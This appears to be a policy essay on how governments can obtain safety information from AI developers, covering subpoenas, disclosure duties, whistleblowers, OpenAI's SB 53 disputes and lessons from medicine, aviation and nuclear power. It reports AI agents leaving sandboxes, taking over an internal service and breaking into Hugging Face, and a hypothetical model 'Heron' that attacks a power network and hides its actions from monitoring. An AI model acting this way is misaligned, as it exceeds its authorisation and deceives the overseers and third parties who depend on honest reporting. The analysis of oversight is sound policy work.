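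A challenge to another AI law gives a little more guidance. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued in December 2025 over a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, but this was not a final ruling.

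The objection is much weaker against a subpoena for existing records. Handing over the log of Heron's test doesn't require its developer to express an opinion. A legislature worried about the First Amendment could therefore rely more on records and test results and less on written opinions about risk.

### Limits on searches

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it restricts document demands only lightly. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency's demand is generally valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. The authority requirement may matter most for AI. A company could resist an FTC question about Heron by arguing that the agency has no power over a model without consumers.

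Businesses have more protection against physical inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business turns them away. A judge can issue one without any suspicion of a crime if the inspectors show that they chose the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting every large developer once a year.

Officials can inspect some "closely regulated" industries without a warrant, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It declined to add hotels. AI developers, which had almost no specific regulation until this year, would probably not qualify either. Nuclear plants accept resident inspectors as a condition of their licences, but AI companies don't need a licence. Congress would probably have to require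 one before it could station inspectors permanently in their offices.

### Trade secrets and stolen files

The Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for publishing data after promising to keep it confidential. But a company has no such claim if it submits data knowing that the government may disclose it. The case is a reason to write clear confidentiality rules, but it doesn't stop officials from seeing secrets in private.

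Theft is a more serious problem. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. A file describing how Heron attacks a power network would attract the same sort of thief. If five governments demanded copies, thieves could steal it from five more places.

Officials can often check a claim without taking the underlying material. They could read the Heron file in a room at the company, or test the model remotely while its weights stayed on the developer's servers. A visit can therefore be safer than a document request, though more intrusive. Governments would still have to write up their findings. Arnold and Llerena want them to share these with federal agencies and close allies, and note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that have signed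 suitable agreements. Wider sharing makes it more likely that someone competent will act, but it also creates more copies that could leak.

### Too few experts

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If it worked in teams of six and each evaluation took the 20 business days that the code recommends, the unit could run six evaluations at a time and about 72 a year, more than the number of important new models. But its staff also have to prepare tests and read companies' answers, and an investigation like the one at Hugging Face could take far longer. The unit looks large enough for routine checks but too small for a year like 2026.

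Hiring people with the right expertise may be harder for governments than hiring enough staff. Of the people credited in the Carnegie study, one has joined California's emergency office, which receives the state's incident reports. Another went to Anthropic, and an adviser went to OpenAI. Governments can't match those companies' pay. Without expertise, officials may ask the wrong questions. In its announcement about the 15 states, Pennsylvania said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but the company was testing it internally. A request for the safety documents from that "release" might have produced nothing useful.

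Governments can borrow expertise, as the EU can by appointing outside experts under Article 92. The White House task force may instead let the industry set up its own regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have one, FINRA, which can demand records and testimony from its members under SEC supervision. A similar body for AI could pay competitive salaries out of members' fees. But there are thousands of brokerage firms and only about half a dozen leading AI developers, so each developer would have much more influence over the people checking it.

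### Political misuse

A government that can demand a company's files can use that power to punish its opponents. Anthropic warned investors that it expected to keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was pitching its shares, and did not confirm the name of any other company. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-leads the White House task force. President Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

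This doesn't prove that the FTC singled Anthropic out. OpenAI received a subpoena too, and Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had submitted 20 visa applications on a government website, which would interest almost any regulator. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that the agency began its investigation in the summer. Outsiders can't tell whether the timing was political, because the agency doesn't publish its reasons.

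Courts offer some protection. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. A frontier developer has the money to bring such a case, though it might hesitate to sue an administration that has already made one company suspend a model. Fixed rules would help more. If the law required officials to examine every developer above a certain size on the same schedule, and to give written reasons for any extra demand, they would find it harder to single out a critic.

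### The cost to smaller companies

Answering a long subpoena is expensive, and a small company pays almost as much as a large one. If the lawyers' and engineers' time cost $500,000, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 5% for a start-up with $10 million. A rival might encourage an investigation to slow the start-up down.

Legislators could limit routine inspections to large developers, as SB 53 does with its heavier duties. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though, because a well-funded laboratory could train a model like Heron before it had sold anything. Computing power is a better test of whom officials may question, because a company that can afford more than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations can usually afford a lawyer. For a smaller company, officials could start with a few questions about one incident and ask for more only if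 the answers justified it.

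## Does mandatory disclosure replace whistleblowers or depend on them?

Officials can't subpoena every developer every month, so most of what they learn will come from reports that companies must send. If the law required Heron's developer to report alarming test results, the evaluator could write up her test as usual and the company's lawyers would send the results to the state. She wouldn't need her own lawyer or face an expected loss of $658,750. But the lawyers can send only what her managers give them. If the managers leave out the blackout test, the state again depends on her to report it.

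A disclosure duty can therefore replace whistleblowers when a company will hand over information once the law requires it. It can't replace them when the company is determined to hide something, but it can make reporting safer.

### What a duty achieves without whistleblowers

No employee has to defy the company to send a required report. Many employees contribute to it, and a manager who dislikes the contents can't accuse any of them of going outside the proper channels.

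Required reports can also come in a standard form. Jacob Coxon's posts, the letter from OpenAI's dismissed researchers and the anonymous accounts in Axios all dealt with different things, so nobody can use them to compare developers. If five developers each reported every quarter how often a model had left its sandbox, an official could see if one company's figure was ten times the others'. That company might have weak sandboxes or unusually good monitoring, and the official would know to ask which. Reports under SB 53 can't yet be compared this way, because each company chooses its own thresholds and measures.

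Finally, people with no inside access can compare a company's actions with its public promises. A watchdog group tried this within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect.

### The Midas Project's complaint

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required, which would also violate SB 53.

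The dispute is over one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. For models with High cyber capability, the table lists protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" as a safeguard, meaning that OpenAI must guard against the model itself doing harm while staff use it. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have done so. OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

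The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, though OpenAI's has some support. The table's risk column includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the safeguards column, where a reader would look for what OpenAI had promised, has no such condition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says the company will clarify it.

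OpenAI's defence also depends on the model really lacking long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI concedes that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer tasks, although it told Nolan that its internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also says in the card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which did not protect against harm well enough for a formal safeguards report.

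The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months after the complaint, the state has announced no finding or fine. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the lawsuit's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

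The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released three models, among them GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. It instead assessed them under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

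The Midas Project based these complaints on public documents, so nobody at OpenAI had to risk their job. But when a risk tier is missing, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI never assessed the risk or assessed it and kept the result private. In the February case, the evidence about weak monitoring came from OpenAI's system card, and if the card had described the monitoring as adequate, only insiders could have contradicted it.

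A company can also respond to such complaints by promising less. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The new version could be stricter or weaker, and SB 53 permits either.

### What a company can leave out

Heron's managers could keep the blackout test from the state without lying outright. They could call it an experiment to keep it out of the quarterly summary of risk assessments. If Heron later hid its actions from the monitoring system, they could classify this as a software fault rather than deception. They could also agree in conversation not to repeat the test, so an auditor would have no written record of the decision.

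Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report risk assessments can itself encourage companies to do fewer of them, or to do them badly, if the law doesn't set a standard for how thorough they must be. An auditor who later reads the file may find it consistent even though a test is missing, but the evaluator who ran the test knows it was left out.

### How a duty protects insiders

Once the law requires a company to report something, hiding it is illegal, so an employee who exposes the concealment is reporting a violation of law. This matters most to employees such as engineers outside the safety team, who have little protection if they report a danger that breaks no law.

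A safety researcher would also have less to prove if she reported concealment rather than a danger. Under SB 53, she needs reasonable cause to believe that a danger could lead to a catastrophe, but to report concealment she needs reasonable cause to believe only that a reportable event happened and that the company didn't report it. The federal trade-secret immunity would cover a report of concealment too, so she could give the Attorney General the test log with less fear of a lawsuit. The Attorney General could then seek a fine for the concealment, but has no clear mandate to act on a lawful danger. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that safety staff can also use the company's anonymous internal channel to report both dangers and breaches of the act.

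All of this depends on how broad the duty to disclose is. SB 53 probably didn't cover the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service in early July, so an engineer who told the state about it would have been reporting a worrying fact rather than a violation. If legislators made such takeovers reportable incidents, they would also protect every employee who reported that the company had concealed one, without changing whistleblower law.

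### Would a company rather pay the fine?

Suppose a developer must report an incident, and reporting it would delay a product launch by 30 days. Each day of delay costs $1 million in lost profit, for a total of $30 million. If the developer stays silent, auditors have a 20% chance of finding the incident and insiders have a 30% chance of reporting it. If these chances are independent, the incident stays hidden with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and is detected with probability 0.44.

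California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. With a 44% chance of being fined, the company loses $440,000 on average by concealing the problem and saves $30 million by avoiding the delay. The expected fine would exceed the cost of the delay only if the delay were shorter than about 11 hours. For the expected fine to equal the $30 million saved, California would have to charge about $68 million ($30 million ÷ 0.44).

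| Auditors find it | Insiders report it | Chance of detection | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Fine needed to match a $30 million delay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0% | 20% | $200,000 | $150 million |
| 20% | 30% | 44% | $440,000 | $68 million |
| 50% | 30% | 65% | $650,000 | $46 million |
| 20% | 60% | 68% | $680,000 | $44 million |

When insiders are willing to come forward, the fine needed to make a company report falls from $150 million to $68 million. But a $1 million fine would be too small even if the company were certain to be caught, because it would lose only $1 million. If detection also forced the company to delay the launch, it would risk both the fine and the cost of the delay, and a fine of about $38 million would be enough. At the same odds of detection, the European Union's maximum fine of $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover has an expected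 cost of $132 million, so the company would do better to report.

The probabilities are guesses and may be optimistic. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. The two chances also may not be independent. Detection falls to 30% if insiders would have reported every incident that auditors find, and rises to 50% if auditors and insiders never catch the same incident.

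Audits might also make insiders less willing to report. An employee who knows that auditors are coming may leave the matter to them. If this cut the chance of detection through insiders from 30% to 10%, the combined chance of detection would be 28%, slightly lower than with insiders alone. A government that introduced audits and then neglected whistleblowers could know less than before.

Companies consider more than fines. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that in September OpenAI gave up releasing a new Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. OpenAI's new safeguards also require more computing, and Constantin puts the extra amount needed for monitoring at about 20%. No fine forced OpenAI to take these steps, but customers and governments were watching it closely after the Hugging Face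 breach. A company that has hidden an incident doesn't face that pressure until someone reveals it.

### Medical devices

Other dangerous industries have had both reporting duties and whistleblowers for decades. American medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning of them. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) studied more than 4.4 million of these reports, from September 2019 to December 2022, in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*. Companies filed 13.6% of them late, and over two-thirds of the late ones came more than six months after the company learned of the event, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, notes that late reports and those with missing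 dates made up nearly 30% of the total.

Many events are never reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. We can't calculate a reporting rate from these figures because they come from different sets of studies with widely varying results, and they count people, not events. But they suggest that many professionals who see a problem don't report it.

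Insiders have exposed much worse undercounting. EndoVascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, sold a device for repairing weakened arteries. According to US prosecutors, it reported 172 malfunctions and concealed another 2,628, so the FDA heard about only 6% of them. An anonymous letter from seven employees helped expose the company, which pleaded guilty in 2003 and paid $92.4 million. Concealing the malfunctions was a crime because the company had a duty to report them, but officials needed the letter to discover the concealment.

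Like the FDA, officials overseeing AI depend on companies for information. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's device database, according to RAPS. But a surgeon can notice a faulty device without the manufacturer's help, whereas nobody outside Heron's developer can see what Heron does on the developer's internal network. Undercounting could therefore be worse in AI.

AI developers could make up for some of this by searching their agents' logs. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls for "active surveillance" of medical devices, in which researchers look for problems in routine health data instead of just waiting for reports. Anthropic found its models' three intrusions in a similar way, and a law could require developers to make such searches.

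### Aviation and the Boeing whistleblowers

NASA's confidential aviation reporting system receives about 100,000 reports a year, many from people describing their own mistakes. NASA removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, several American pilots used the system to report problems with the model. The Dallas Morning News found that some had described the plane's nose suddenly pitching down, and that one had called the flight manual "almost criminally insufficient". A second MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

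The pilots could describe what the plane did, but people at Boeing knew how its software worked. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive officials about that software. Although Boeing had a duty to inform the regulator, the regulator approved the plane without understanding a crucial part of it.

An internal warning had not helped either. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged his superiors to halt production in June 2018, four months before the first crash. He was worried about exhausted workers and rushed assembly. Investigators attributed the crashes mainly to other causes, so listening to him might not have prevented them.

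In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight. Workers had removed the panel at the factory and reinstalled it without four bolts. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, but investigators never found one. An inspector who checks the paperwork may not learn about a job that workers didn't record. Federal regulators said they received more than 100 whistleblower reports about Boeing in the first months of 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Some of the whistleblowers had probably been worried for years and spoke up once they thought somebody would listen.

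A confidential reporting system run by a body that can't punish anyone would suit an engineer who had left a sandbox open by mistake. It would do less for Heron's evaluator, who was one of only a handful of witnesses and could be identified even with the name removed. Removing names can protect pilots because there are tens of thousands of them.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of serious events within hours and have resident inspectors, but a whistleblower still mattered at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer there, realised that during refuelling the plant was moving all of a reactor's hot fuel into a cooling pool at once, which its safety analysis didn't allow for. Managers resisted his warnings, and the commission's staff had known about the practice and let it continue. Time magazine put him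 on its cover in March 1996. By April all three reactors at the plant were out of operation, and one never restarted. In 1999 the owner pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including making false statements to the commission, and paid $10 million.

In 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the company that ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant how it had inspected the reactor's lid. The company gave misleading answers, and the commission let the reactor run about six weeks past its original deadline for a shutdown. In 2002, workers found a hole in the lid. The damage kept the plant closed for two years, at a cost of roughly $600 million. The company later paid a $5.45 million fine and $28 million to resolve a criminal case.

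The fines were small compared with that loss, so the company's strongest reason to be honest was the risk to its own reactor. An AI developer may not have this incentive, because the damage can fall on another company, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Legislators would need to set larger fines for AI companies to make up for the missing incentive.

Reactors also change slowly enough for inspectors to learn what normal operation looks like. AI developers change their models and tests constantly, so officials will probably depend more on staff to tell them when something is wrong.

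These cases from medicine, aviation and nuclear power are famous because something went badly wrong. When a company reports a problem honestly and fixes it, few people hear about it. We can therefore use the cases to learn how disclosure fails, but not to estimate how often it does.

### Does disclosure just produce paperwork?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that requiring companies to give people information rarely helps them make better decisions. Most people don't read disclosures, many who do can't understand them, and each new one leaves less attention for the rest. Legislators keep passing these laws because they look cheap and few people object to them, and as a result they may neglect rules that would work better. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked people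 shopping for software online and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows how this criticism might apply to AI. OpenAI admits near the end of this long technical document that its monitoring of internal use didn't adequately protect against harm. Five months later, agents running on other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't predict that attack in the card, and it happened during a test rather than in ordinary internal use. But publishing a weakness doesn't fix it, and a long report full of test results can reassure readers who never reach the admission.

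Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about disclosures meant to help ordinary people choose a mortgage or a medical treatment. A safety framework, by contrast, can be useful even if almost nobody reads it, provided that the few who do, such as staff at the Midas Project, are competent and can act on what they find.

Disclosure can also change how companies behave before anyone reads the result. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal rule required the larger ones to mail customers an annual report listing any violations of drinking water standards. Those suppliers cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%, presumably because their managers didn't want to report violations to every customer.

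But water suppliers measure contamination against limits that the government sets, while AI companies write their own frameworks and choose their own tests. So the Massachusetts result is better evidence for publishing counts of clearly defined incidents than long descriptions of how a company manages risk. Expert readers also need someone to act on what they find. The Midas Project read the documents closely and made a specific allegation, and ten months later the public still doesn't know whether the state agrees with it.

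False reassurance is hardest to detect in confidential reports, which outsiders can't read. Employees could spot it, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to show them what it tells the state about its internal models. Legislators could require the company to show each summary to the people whose tests it covers before sending it to the state. Heron's evaluator would then see whether the summary mentioned the blackout. If leaving out the test made the summary misleading, she could report a violation of the law.
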